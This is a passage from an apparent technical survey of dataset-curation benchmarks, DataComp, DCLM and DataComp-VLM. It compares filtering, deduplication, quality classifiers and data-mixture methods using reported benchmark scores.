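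| Scale | ImageNet, DataComp-1B's filter | ImageNet, DFN | Average, DataComp-1B's filter | Average, DFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 29.7% | 37.1% | 0.328 | 0.373 |
| large | 63.1% | 67.8% | 0.537 | 0.560 |
| xlarge | 79.2% | 81.4% | 0.663 | 0.669 |

The lead in average score shrinks with each increase in scale, from 0.045 at medium to 0.006 at xlarge. Both filters keep a fixed share of the pool, so the number of passes over the filtered data doesn't change with scale and can't explain why the lead shrinks.

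Much of the improvement on ImageNet comes from fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet's training images and the captioned photographs. Without that step, the DFN reached 62.4% on ImageNet at large scale, slightly below DataComp-1B's filter, though its average was higher (0.550 against 0.537). Fine-tuning added more than five points on ImageNet but only 0.010 to the average. In a separate comparison with ViT-B/16 models, fine-tuning added 3.3 points on ImageNet and lowered the average from 0.612 to 0.609.

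DataComp's rules allow this use of the training images, though it tailors the training set to the test. But Fang and colleagues show that the effect goes beyond ImageNet's own photographs. When they added ImageNet's training images directly to the training set, accuracy rose on ImageNet and on a close copy of it, but not on ObjectNet or on test sets of sketches and artistic renderings. Using the images to fine-tune the filter instead raised accuracy on all of these. The filter can only select from CommonPool's varied pictures, so the model trains on a much wider range of images than ImageNet contains.

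The private captions are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to build on this work, because outsiders can't rebuild the filter without them. They were most useful for training the filter, and adding all 357 million pairs to DFN-2B as training data made almost no difference. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the DFN using Conceptual 12M instead. After fine-tuning, the reproduction led to 34.2% on ImageNet and an average of 0.348 at medium scale, which beats DataComp-1B's filter but falls well short of the original's 37.1% and 0.373. Fang and colleagues trained their own public version on about 30 million public pairs, without the fine-tuning. It did slightly better than OpenAI's CLIP as a filter at both medium and large scale.

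### What the CLIP score misses

CLIP can read text in images, so it gives a high score to a book cover with its title in large letters and a caption that repeats the title, even if the cover has no other content. Training on many such pairs teaches a model to read text, which is of little use for recognising birds. *T-MARS* (2023) paints over any text in an image with the average colour of the surrounding pixels before computing the CLIP score. It then drops the pairs that matched only because of the text and trains on the original images from the remaining pairs. This did 2% better on ImageNet than removing every image that contains text, presumably because many of those images also show something worth learning.

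An image and its caption can also get a high CLIP score when they match but neither contains much information. *HYPE* (2024) gives the example of a website screenshot captioned with the site's address. The method therefore also measures how specific each image and each caption is.

It gets this measure from MERU, a version of CLIP that places images and captions in a hyperbolic space, a curved space in which general items lie near the centre and specific ones lie further out. Each caption x has a cone extending outwards from it, and the images that the caption could describe should lie inside. The half-width of the cone is

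aper(x) = sin⁻¹( 2K / (√c ‖x‖) )

where K is a constant, c sets the curvature of the space, and ‖x‖ grows with the caption's distance from the centre. A vague caption such as "picture" lies near the centre and has a wide cone. If ext(x, y) is the angle at which image y lies from the axis of the cone, then the amount by which the image falls outside it is

L(x, y) = max(0, ext(x, y) − aper(x))

An image's specificity is the average of L over a large set of reference captions. It is high if few of those captions could describe the image. A caption's specificity is the average of L over a set of reference images. HYPE's score for a pair is the sum of these two specificities, the CLIP score, MERU's measure of how well the image and caption match, and a bonus for images that pass DataComp's ImageNet clustering step. Combined with a DFN, HYPE took first place in DataComp's filtering track at the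 small and medium scales. Since the winning entry combined several filters, its rank doesn't show how much the specificity measure contributed.

A cheaper correction uses the loss that CLIP minimises in training. Nicolicioiu and colleagues attribute the idea to Wang and colleagues (2024). The CLIP score of pair i depends only on s(i, i), the similarity between the image and its own caption. The negative of the training loss is

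s(i, i)/τ − log Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ)

and the second term lowers the score if the image also resembles other captions in the batch. A matching formula does the same for the caption. Suppose two images each have a similarity of 0.30 to their own captions. The first has a similarity of at most 0.10 to any other caption, while the second reaches 0.28 with dozens of them. A cut-off on the CLIP score treats the two pairs as equally good, but the loss ranks the second one much lower. This penalises generic pairs, as HYPE does, without needing a second kind of model.

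### Filtering without a pretrained model

All of these methods use a filter whose own training is left out of the compute budget. OpenAI's CLIP processed about 13 billion examples during training, a thousand times as many as a small-scale DataComp run that uses it as a filter. Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that results obtained this way mix the benefit of selecting data with the benefit of reusing what the older model learned. They wanted to find out whether a model could filter its own training data and still benefit when the filter's training is counted.

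In the first experiment, they trained a model on the unfiltered small pool, used it to select the top 30% of pairs, trained a new model from scratch on those, and repeated the process. The average score rose from 0.135 in the first round to 0.156 in the fourth, close to the 0.158 from OpenAI's filter. But a single model trained on the unfiltered pool for as long as all four rounds combined reached 0.184, so restarting each round wasted training.

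Their main method, Self-Filtering, keeps training the same model. After every 12.8 million examples, the model scores the whole pool, and the top 30% of pairs get double weight in the next round. The other pairs stay in the mixture, so the model can still learn from a difficult pair that it scored too low early on.

After eight rounds, Self-Filtering reached 9.6% on ImageNet, compared with 9.0% for equally long training on the unfiltered pool. Across three runs with different random starting points, these figures varied by only about 0.1 points, so the gain is probably real. The averages over the 38 tests were 0.192 and 0.190, with a standard deviation of about 0.011, so that difference could easily be chance. A new model trained from scratch on the final mixture reached 9.9% on ImageNet. The best mixture built with OpenAI's filter reached 9.8%, so Self-Filtering worked about as well as a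 filter trained on more than a hundred times as many examples.

Self-Filtering depends on a model becoming a better filter as it improves. This is compatible with the findings of Fang and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Fang and colleagues compared models trained on different data, and the quality of that data mattered most. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared successive versions of one model in a single training run, so the data source stayed the same.

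### Open CLIP datasets in 2026

DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are both public, and DFN-2B produces the better model at equal compute. A model trained on DFN-2B scored 81.4% on ImageNet, the highest result Fang and colleagues report at the xlarge scale for any training set, including OpenAI's private one. They also added 30 billion other web images to CommonPool and trained a larger model, which reached 84.4%. That score is not comparable with DataComp's because the pool and model were larger and training used more compute.

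Researchers still used CommonPool in 2026, and OpenAI's CLIP was still the standard filter to compare against. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B both depend on that model for their selection, and DFN-2B also depends on the private captions. Self-Filtering needs neither, but Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested it only on the small and medium pools, and the medium pool is a hundredth the size of the full one.

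## Building a language-model training set in DCLM

Li and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline by extracting text from web pages, discarding pages that failed simple rules, removing duplicates, and then keeping the tenth of the remaining documents that a classifier ranked highest. This reduced DCLM-Pool's 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, about 1.6%.

DCLM chose between methods by training models on the data each one produced. The project ran 416 experiments, which took about 859,000 H100 hours of training, but it could still vary only one step at a time. The experiments therefore can't rule out, for example, that a different extractor would have worked better with a different classifier.

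Papers on DCLM usually multiply CORE and EXTENDED scores by 100, so a CORE score of 30.2 means 0.302.

### Choosing the rules

The first experiments compared four public datasets at the 7B-1x scale. C4 scored 34.2 on CORE, Dolma 35.0, RedPajama 35.3 and RefinedWeb 36.9. Dolma and RedPajama include Wikipedia and other curated sources, while RefinedWeb contains only filtered web pages, so careful filtering seemed to matter more than including curated sources. Li and colleagues therefore adopted RefinedWeb's rules as a set, dropping pages with unwanted addresses, unsuitable lengths or heavy repetition.

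Rules like these also throw away good text. In *Nemotron-CC*, a paper on a dataset Nvidia built from Common Crawl, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that a similar set of rules removed 18% of the tokens that another classifier rated as high quality. When they exempted the highly rated pages from the rules, their model's MMLU score rose from 54.1 to 57.5, while its average on nine other tests fell from 60.9 to 60.6.

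### Extracting the text

A crawler saves a page's HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. Building a training set from these pages requires separating the article from the menus, adverts and copyright notices around it. Common Crawl supplies already extracted text in WET files, but those files keep most of the clutter. In one of the paper's examples, the WET version of a short question about dashes also contains dozens of links to unrelated questions and a list of the site's sister sites.

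Li and colleagues compared the WET files with two open-source extractors at the 1B-1x scale, applying RefinedWeb's rules to each output.

| Extractor | CORE | EXTENDED | Tokens per page | Megabytes per second, per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WET files | 20.7 | 12.2 | 2,824 | – |
| trafilatura | 24.5 | 12.5 | 1,179 | 0.56 |
| resiliparse | 24.1 | 13.4 | 1,329 | 4.55 |

DCLM uses resiliparse because it scored about as well as trafilatura and ran eight times as fast. Either one raises CORE by more than three points over WET files, which is more than the quality classifier later added at the same scale. C4, RedPajama and Dolma all use WET files, which may partly explain their lower scores in the first comparison.

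### Removing duplicates

The web contains many copies of the same text, some exact and some with a different header or footer. Li and colleagues tested two ways of finding them.

The older method has two stages. MinHash compares documents by the sets of five-token sequences they contain. For documents with sets A and B, the Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

and MinHash estimates it from short codes, without comparing every pair of documents in full. The program deletes near-copies, aiming at documents with a similarity of about 0.8 or more. A second program then sorts the text into a structure called a suffix array and deletes any passage of 50 or more tokens that occurs elsewhere in the collection.

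The newer method uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of what a program has already seen. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the program computes k different hashes of it and sets the k bits they point to. If all k bits for a new item are already 1, the program treats the item as seen. It never misses a true repeat, but it sometimes mistakes a new item for an old one. For n items and a false-positive rate of ε, the best settings are

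k = −ln ε / ln 2 and m = −n ln ε / (ln 2)²

where m is the number of bits. At ε = 0.01, this comes to about seven hashes and fewer than ten bits per item.

The program goes through the documents in order and breaks each paragraph into overlapping sequences of 13 tokens. If more than 80% of a paragraph's sequences are already in the filter, it deletes the paragraph. Otherwise it adds the new sequences to the filter. If more than 80% of a whole document's sequences were already in the filter, it deletes the document. False positives do little harm because it takes many at once to cause a wrong deletion. If 60 of a document's 100 sequences are true repeats, the chance of wrongly deleting it is below one in 100 million.

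At 1B-1x, deduplication with the Bloom filter raised CORE from 24.7 to 26.8 and removed 26% of the tokens. Combining exact matching, MinHash and suffix arrays also reached 26.8 but removed 41%. At 7B-2x, with the quality classifier added, the Bloom filter scored 45.3 and MinHash with suffix arrays scored 45.5. The Bloom filter was easier to run on very large collections, so Li and colleagues used it for DCLM-Baseline.

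When the program also checked paragraphs as short as 5 tokens, MMLU at 7B-2x fell from 44.3 to 32.5. CORE stayed at 44.5, so a group tracking only that score would have missed the damage. That run also split the data into more pieces, but MMLU still fell, by a smaller amount, in a 7B-1x comparison with the same number of pieces. Short lines such as "1 stick of butter" appear in thousands of recipes, and deleting them ruins the lists they belong to.

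DCLM-Baseline still contains many near-copies, because Li and colleagues deduplicated it in 100 pieces and did not compare documents across pieces. When they ran MinHash over the finished dataset, it marked 85% of the documents for removal. Su and colleagues estimate that about 1 trillion of the 3.8 trillion tokens are unique.

This seems to do no harm in the benchmark, probably because a 7B-2x run draws only 276 billion tokens from the dataset, roughly a quarter of its unique text, so the run rarely repeats a page. But a developer who trained a model on DCLM-Baseline for 15 trillion tokens would use each unique token about 15 times on average.

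### The quality classifier

The last step uses fastText, a library for training small text classifiers. A fastText model has a vector for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. It averages the vectors for everything in a document into a single vector x and computes

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts the word vectors, w and b until good examples score near 1 and bad ones near 0. The model ignores word order beyond neighbouring pairs and has no way to check whether a document is true. It is also very cheap to run.

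Li and colleagues trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive and half negative. The negatives were random web pages that had passed the rules. Some of the positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, mostly conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers left out ELI5 questions with fewer than three comments or no well-rated answer, and paired each remaining question with its highest-scoring answer.

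They then ranked every document by P(good) and kept the top 10%. The table shows the results at 7B-1x when they changed the positive examples or the share they kept.

| Positive examples | Share kept | CORE | MMLU | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
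| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |

OpenWebText2 consists of pages that Reddit users linked to, and the mixture in the fourth row imitates the positives that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The instruction-style examples beat that mixture by 3.5 points on CORE and Wikipedia alone by 5.3. A separate run with the same training settings but no classifier scored 38.3, so filtering with the conventional positives probably made the dataset worse than using no classifier.

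These runs used a lower learning rate than DCLM later adopted. A model trained on data selected by the OpenHermes and ELI5 filter scored 44.1 on CORE and 38.3 on MMLU at a higher rate.

The pool was so large that the stricter cut added little repetition, but the evidence for 10% over 15% is weaker than it looks. The 10% cut scores 1.2 points higher on CORE, the two are level on EXTENDED, and the MMLU scores are too close to chance to be much evidence either way.

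### Why instruction-style examples worked

Li and colleagues wanted well-written positive examples covering many subjects, and questions with answers provide both. Another possible explanation is that the classifier picks pages that look like the tests, which also consist largely of questions with answers.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats in the data. They sorted web pages into 24 topics, such as health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials, then gave an otherwise unfiltered dataset the same proportions that the filter produces. For the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of pages rated as educational, matching the proportions alone delivered up to 84% of the gain. Matching them worked considerably less well for DCLM's classifier, even though it strongly favours certain formats.

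DCLM's classifier must therefore also select better pages within each category. This rules out the simplest version of the test-resemblance explanation, that the classifier just adds more question-and-answer pages. The classifier could still favour prose that resembles a good answer, because the 24 formats are too coarse to separate such prose from other prose.

The benchmarks influenced the choice of positive examples. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out that Li and colleagues tried several candidate sets and kept the one with the best benchmark results. Nobody trained the classifier on test questions, but the benchmarks helped determine which text it rates as high quality.

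### The other filters

At 1B-1x, Li and colleagues compared fastText with seven other ways of selecting documents.

| Filter | What it keeps | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| No further filter | Everything left after rules and deduplication | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Pages on sites that other sites link to most | 26.1 |
| SemDeDup | One page from each group with very similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Embedding classifier | Pages that a linear classifier prefers, using vectors from a language model | 27.2 |
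| AskLLM | Pages that a chat model calls suitable for training | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Pages whose words a small language model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | Pages where the small model is confident that the next word is one of a few candidates | 29.2 |
| fastText | Pages that resemble OpenHermes and ELI5 | 30.2 |

DCLM tested PageRank more thoroughly than the table shows. It split the data into fifths by PageRank score, and training on any one of them gave worse results than training on a random sample of the whole.

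Of the methods that lost to fastText, AskLLM is the most surprising. Li and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the first 1,024 tokens of each page and asked whether the page was well structured, informative and free of harmful content. They used the probability of "yes" as the score. Mistral captures far more of a page's meaning than fastText does, but its scores rest on a guess about what makes a page useful for training, whereas the winning fastText classifier was developed by trial and error with actual training runs.

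The ranking in the middle of the table may not be reliable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't sufficiently explore how much scores vary between repeated runs, so a gap of 0.2 between two filters could easily be due to chance.

FastText also needs less compute. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens with a classifier based on a language model would take about 6,000 H100 hours. A large company could afford that, but it is almost as much compute as a complete 7B-2x training run. Other dataset builders have reused DCLM's approach. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DCLM classifier with a second fastText model, and *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes tests of a classifier trained on the same kind of positive examples.

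### Human judgments of quality

Li and colleagues tested whether people can recognise good training documents, an ability that would let developers check a filter by reading what it keeps. They asked 16 English-speaking AI graduate students and professors, all volunteers, to rate 499 random documents as good or bad for training a language model, with three people rating each document. The raters agreed with each other 71% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 281 documents.

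Li and colleagues then measured how well each filter matched the majority verdicts. They used ROC-AUC, the chance that a filter scores a random "good" document above a random "bad" one. Random guessing would give 50%. They compared each filter's ROC-AUC with the CORE score of a 1B-1x model trained on the filter's selection.

How well a filter agreed with human judgments had no clear relationship to the CORE score of a model trained on its data. AskLLM matched the humans best, at about 82%, but its data led to a CORE score of only about 28.5. The best and worst fastText filters both matched the humans about 73% of the time, and several fastText filters led to scores above 31. The relationship also differed between individual tests. Agreement with humans went with slightly higher scores on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, and with lower scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

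Part of the reason may be that the volunteers were instructed to look for harmful content as well as usefulness, so a rude but informative page could count as bad. They also judged documents one at a time, whereas a training set needs variety. A person might approve ten good recipes in a row without noticing that the tenth adds little. Li and colleagues suggest lack of variety as an explanation but did not test it.

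The experiment shows that agreement with a few hundred human ratings is a poor way to choose between filters. A developer who has read some of a filter's output and liked it still doesn't know whether the filter will produce a better model. The experiment doesn't show that people would build a bad dataset, because nobody trained a model on documents people had chosen.

### Adding curated sources

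Most developers mix web text with sources they consider reliable. Li and colleagues tried this at 1B-1x with the proportions Meta used for Llama 1. The mixture was 67% web text, and the rest came from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub.

| Web text | CORE, web only | CORE, with curated sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama's web portion | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
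| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

Adding the curated sources raised the scores of the weaker datasets but lowered DCLM-Baseline's score by 1.2 points. This may be because the curated sources are better than average web text but worse, for these tests, than the top tenth of it.

Li and colleagues then passed the curated sources through the same fastText classifier and added only the highest-scoring parts. DCLM-Baseline alone scored 31.7 this time. Adding filtered arXiv papers gave 31.5, Wikipedia 31.0, books 30.6 and GitHub 30.0.

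The size of the loss from mixing is uncertain. DCLM-Baseline scores 30.2, 31.1 and 31.7 across the paper's experiments at this scale, perhaps because the versions of the dataset differed slightly, and that spread is as large as the loss. But all five mixtures scored below the web-only data they were compared with, so adding curated sources doesn't seem to help.

The result also depends on what CORE measures. Most of its 22 tests concern language, common sense and general knowledge, so training on code or mathematics does little to raise a model's score. Li and colleagues added both to the training data when they wanted a broadly useful model.

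### The scaled-up model

To see whether DCLM-Baseline would hold up in a much longer run, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, more than nine times the budget of the largest benchmark scale. They departed from the benchmark's recipe in several ways:

1. They added code from the StarCoder dataset and mathematics from ProofPile2, and trained on the mixture for 2 trillion tokens.
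2. They made two separate cool-downs, final stretches in which the learning rate falls to almost nothing. These used 200 billion and 270 billion tokens. The data was 70% DCLM-Baseline, with a stricter cut that kept the top 7%, and 30% mathematics.
3. They averaged the parameters of the two resulting models, giving the second one a weight of 0.8.
4. They trained for about another 100 billion tokens to extend the context length from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

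The final model scored 63.7 on MMLU and 57.1 on CORE. Among models with public training data, MAP-Neo had the best earlier MMLU score, 57.1, and it used more compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2 on MMLU with 6.6 times as much compute as the DCLM model.

DCLM-Baseline accounts for only part of the model's MMLU score of 63.7, because the cool-downs raised the score by more than ten points, from about 52. They lowered the learning rate, tightened the filter and added mathematics at the same time, and the paper reports no cool-down on the unchanged mixture that would separate these effects. The 7B-2x benchmark run provides cleaner evidence. In that run, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline alone scored 50.8 after 276 billion tokens, compared with 45.8 for Llama 2 7B after 2 trillion.

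These results are from 2024, when 63.7 was already below the scores of the best open-weight models of similar size. Qwen-2 7B, whose training data is private, scored 71.9 in the same comparison. By the end of that year, Su and colleagues had trained an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 70.3, using 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from their own dataset.

By 2026, much smaller models were getting close to DCLM's score. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) lists Apertus v1.1 4B at 57.3 on MMLU. That model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, so it used a little over a third of the compute of the scaled-up DCLM model. Its architecture and training recipe also differ from DCLM's, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the progress came from data.

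### Later datasets measured against DCLM-Baseline

Many later papers compare their data with DCLM-Baseline, but few keep DCLM's whole recipe. Even the way the CORE score is calculated varies a little. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) describes a version that replaces negative task scores with zero, which raises the average of any model that does worse than guessing on some tasks.

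The comparison with FineWeb-Edu is the cleanest, because Li and colleagues trained models on it themselves. At 7B-1x, FineWeb-Edu scored 38.7 on CORE and 26.3 on MMLU, compared with 44.1 and 38.3 for DCLM-Baseline. At 7B-2x, the scores were 41.9 and 37.3, against 48.9 and 50.8.

Wettig and colleagues kept DCLM's 1B-1x pool and training setup but replaced the tests with nine of their own. They asked whether choosing the right proportions of topics and formats would improve on a quality filter. They trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures, used the results to predict which mixture would do best on MMLU and HellaSwag, and then applied the quality filter separately within each category.

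This raised the average for DCLM's classifier from 55.1 to 56.1, and for FineWeb-Edu's from 54.2 to 56.2. Part of the improvement came from the two targeted tests. On the other seven, the average gain was about 0.7 points for DCLM's classifier and 1.6 for FineWeb-Edu's. The smaller gain for DCLM's classifier may just reflect its stronger starting point.

#### Getting more text out of the crawl

A filter that keeps only a tenth of the web becomes a problem when developers run out of text. To keep more, Su and colleagues combined DCLM's classifier with two of their own and gave each document the highest of its three scores. They had noticed that DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers often disagree. Of the documents that at least one of them rated as high quality, only 10% got that rating from both.

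The combined classifier marked 25% of tokens as high quality, against 11% for DCLM's classifier alone. Models trained on the two selections did about equally well. The model trained on the combined selection averaged 59.4 on nine tests and the one trained on DCLM's averaged 58.4, but one test, Social IQA, accounts for the whole difference. The main benefit of combining classifiers was therefore that it yielded more than twice as much text of similar quality.

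They also had a language model rewrite documents, for example as question-and-answer pairs. About half of their high-quality subset, Nemotron-CC-HQ, is rewritten text. To compare it with DCLM-Baseline, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens for each dataset, using their own fixed recipe. The dataset under test supplied 73% of the tokens, and a constant mix of code, papers, books and other sources supplied the other 27%. The model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ scored 59.0 on MMLU, against 53.4 for DCLM-Baseline, and averaged 60.1 on ten tests, against 57.0.

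That comparison is fair, since only the web data changed, but more than half of the gain came from MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Both are multiple-choice tests, and some of the synthetic text consists of such questions, so the model may have learned the multiple-choice format as well as more facts.

Another experiment supports this suspicion. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 3-billion-parameter models trained on Nvidia's question-and-answer data with models trained on DCLM-Baseline. Training on the question-and-answer data gave a higher MMLU score (38.0 against 25.1) but almost the same CORE score (36.3 against 36.2).

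#### Rewriting what the filter discards

Nguyen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, rewrote documents by giving each one to Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, and asking it to work out the document's purpose and write a better version. They filtered the new versions with a fastText classifier and mixed the top 10% with DCLM-Baseline. About 82% of the added text came from documents that DCLM's filter would have discarded.

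They kept DCLM's model sizes, training budgets and hyperparameters but changed the training code and the tokenizer. They also shrank the pool to imitate a shortage of text. At 7B-1x, it held 345 billion tokens instead of 7.85 trillion, so the model saw each token that passed DCLM's filter four times.

| Training data, 7B-1x | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's filter | 42.0 | 32.6 |
| DCLM's filter, twice as large a pool | 42.5 | 35.6 |
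| DCLM's filter plus rewritten text | 44.5 | 44.7 |

Adding rewritten text worked better than doubling the supply of real text. Rewritten text alone did worse than filtered web text at the two smaller scales where it was tested, so it seems to work as a supplement to real text.

The benchmark's training budget leaves out the compute used for rewriting. At two operations per parameter per token, reading 345 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations. That is more than eight times the compute of the 7B-1x training run, and it excludes the compute Llama used to generate the new text. Using this much compute could still make sense for a company that will train many models on the result. Some of the gain may also have come from information Llama had learned in its own training.

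#### Aiming at the tests on purpose

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which explicitly selects documents for their similarity to benchmark questions. BETR takes questions from the training sets of chosen benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents, and converts them all to vectors. It ranks the documents by their similarity to each question, then scores each document based on its best rank for any question. Finally, it trains a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10% and applies the classifier to the rest of the pool.

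BETR uses much the same pool and type of classifier as DCLM, and mainly changes the examples that teach the classifier what to keep. Its evaluation used a different recipe and ten tests, one of which is MMLU. Across more than 500 training runs, DCLM-Baseline needed about 2.1 times as much compute as BETR to reach the same accuracy.

That figure comes from targeting the same ten benchmarks used for the final scores, though with different questions. When BETR targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, it still matched or beat DCLM-Baseline on the ten. So its advantage doesn't come only from matching the data to the benchmarks used for scoring, but it is likely to be smaller for a developer who cares about something no benchmark covers.

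The same experiments bear on DCLM's choice to keep 10%. The best share to keep grew with compute, from the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs to the top 30% at 10²³. If the share grows steadily between those points, 10% would be best at around 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, close to the 7B-1x scale at which Li and colleagues chose their cutoff. Their scaled-up model used about 10²³ FLOPs, so a looser filter might have worked better, though the best share may differ between BETR's ranking and theirs.

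## Mixing datasets for vision-language models in DataComp-VLM

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and outputs text. A user can show it a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total. CLIP can't answer this, because it only measures how well an image and a piece of text match. Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) built *DataComp-VLM*, a benchmark for VLM training data, and found that the proportions of different kinds of data in the mix matter more than filtering. This appears to conflict with the results from DataComp and DCLM, where better filters produced most of the gains.

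### What the model has learned before the contest starts

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a paper by the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes the usual way to build a VLM. Developers connect a separately trained vision encoder and language model with a small network called a projector. The projector converts the encoder's vectors into vectors that the language model can process like text tokens. The language model then predicts the next text token, as in DCLM, but with the image earlier in its input.

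DataComp-VLM's medium-scale reference model has about 2 billion parameters. According to the model card for mlfoundations' *dcvlm-2b-model*, it combines the InternViT-300M vision encoder with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B language model. Its InternVL-2.5 architecture cuts an image into up to 12 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, which lets the model read small print.

The card describes the model as "pretrained from scratch" on the benchmark's data. This must refer to the joint training of the assembled model, because the card lists the pretrained InternViT as the base model and the joint training used only 25 billion tokens. DCLM's models of similar size train on about that much text and barely beat guessing on MMLU, whereas this model scores 60.5 on a group of knowledge tests, so most of that knowledge probably came from Qwen's earlier training.

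A VLM's score therefore depends partly on data that Alibaba chose and never published, whereas a model in DataComp or DCLM learns only from the submitted dataset. Comparisons between datasets are still fair, because every model starts from the same pretrained components, but the results may not hold for other components. Plain text, for instance, might look more valuable with a language model that had been trained on less of it. Starting from a pretrained language model would also defeat a test of hazard filters, because keeping virology out of the joint training can't remove what the model has already learned about it.

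### Four kinds of training data

CLIP trains only on images with captions. DataComp-VLM's corpus also contains three other kinds of data, and the table shows how much of each went into the 2B reference model.

| Kind of data | Example | Share of training | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | A photograph of a harbour with the caption "fishing boats at low tide" | 10% | 2.5 billion |
| Interleaved documents | A recipe page with pictures between the steps | 5% | 1.25 billion |
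| Plain text | An encyclopaedia article | 15% | 3.75 billion |
| Visual instruction data | A receipt, the question "What is the total?" and the answer | 70% | 17.5 billion |

Captions train the model to connect words with what things look like. Interleaved documents train it to relate a passage of text to several pictures, and plain text helps preserve the language model's existing abilities while it learns to use images. Instruction data trains the model to find the part of an image that a question is about and answer in a suitable form.

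### The rules and the cost of an entry

Farina and colleagues collected 160 datasets totaling 6 trillion multimodal tokens. Entrants can filter this corpus, change the mix of its sources, reformat the examples or change how they sample them. The models have between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and train on between 6.25 billion and 200 billion tokens. There are up to 52 tests across nine domains, and the main score is the average on a core set of 33.

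Training the 2B model took about 640 H100 hours, or almost four weeks on a single chip. The largest run uses four times as many parameters and eight times as many tokens, so it would take about 20,000 H100 hours if training time grows in proportion to both. That is nearly three times as many as DCLM's largest run took.

The organisers needed far more than that for their own experiments. EuroHPC JU, which manages Europe's shared supercomputers, awarded the project 82,500 node hours on the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy, according to its record, *DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)*. The project aimed to learn how well common multimodal filters work, whether their usefulness changes with model scale, how best to mix data sources, and whether the benefits last through later training.

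### Choosing the mixture

A filter judges individual examples, whereas a mixture sets how much of the training each source supplies. If source k holds nₖ tokens and gets a share wₖ of a training budget B, then

passes over source k = wₖ × B / nₖ

Suppose a collection of chart questions contains 5 billion tokens and makes up 20% of the training tokens. Training on 25 billion tokens goes through the collection once, while training on 200 billion goes through it eight times. The same proportions can therefore lead to very different amounts of repetition at different scales.

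Nobody can test every mixture of 160 datasets. Even choosing between a high and a low share for each gives 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Grouping the datasets into four kinds leaves only three shares to choose, since the four must add up to 100%.

Farina and colleagues found that mixtures of mostly instruction data had an advantage over mixtures of mostly captions, and that this advantage grew with scale. One possible explanation is that captions first help the model connect the encoder's vectors with words, but add less after that. A model that can already name the objects in a picture learns little from another caption naming them, but it can still learn from a question that requires it to read a graph.

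Instruction data may also do well because it resembles the tests. Most VLM tests present an image and a question, and so does most visual instruction data. DCLM's classifier may do well for the same reason. If the resemblance explains much of instruction data's advantage, that advantage could shrink once developers fine-tune the models being compared on instructions, as they usually do before releasing an assistant. The 2B reference model has had no such fine-tuning, so its score can't show whether the advantage would shrink.

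Small experiments can underestimate this growing advantage and still pick the right mixture. If an instruction-heavy mixture leads by one point with a small model and five with a large one, both experiments favour the same mixture. *DecoupleMix* (2026) describes another method for choosing VLM mixtures, which scores each candidate dataset as a whole to keep the search manageable with hundreds of sources. It reports that proportions found with small proxy models carried over to larger models and datasets without further tuning. This is compatible with Farina and colleagues' result if the best mixture stays the same as its lead grows.

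### How much better the resulting dataset is

Farina and colleagues built a training set called DCVLM-Baseline. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on it for 200 billion tokens scored 63.6% on the 33 core tests, 5.4 points higher than with FineVision, which they consider the best earlier open dataset for training VLMs.

At the 2B scale, with 25 billion tokens, the lead was only 1.1 points. The model card gives a breakdown by type of test:

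| Tests | FineVision | DCVLM-Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General understanding | 55.3 | 62.3 | +7.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.6 | 60.5 | −2.1 |
| Reading text and charts | 51.9 | 45.8 | −6.1 |
| Vision-centric | 45.8 | 47.3 | +1.5 |
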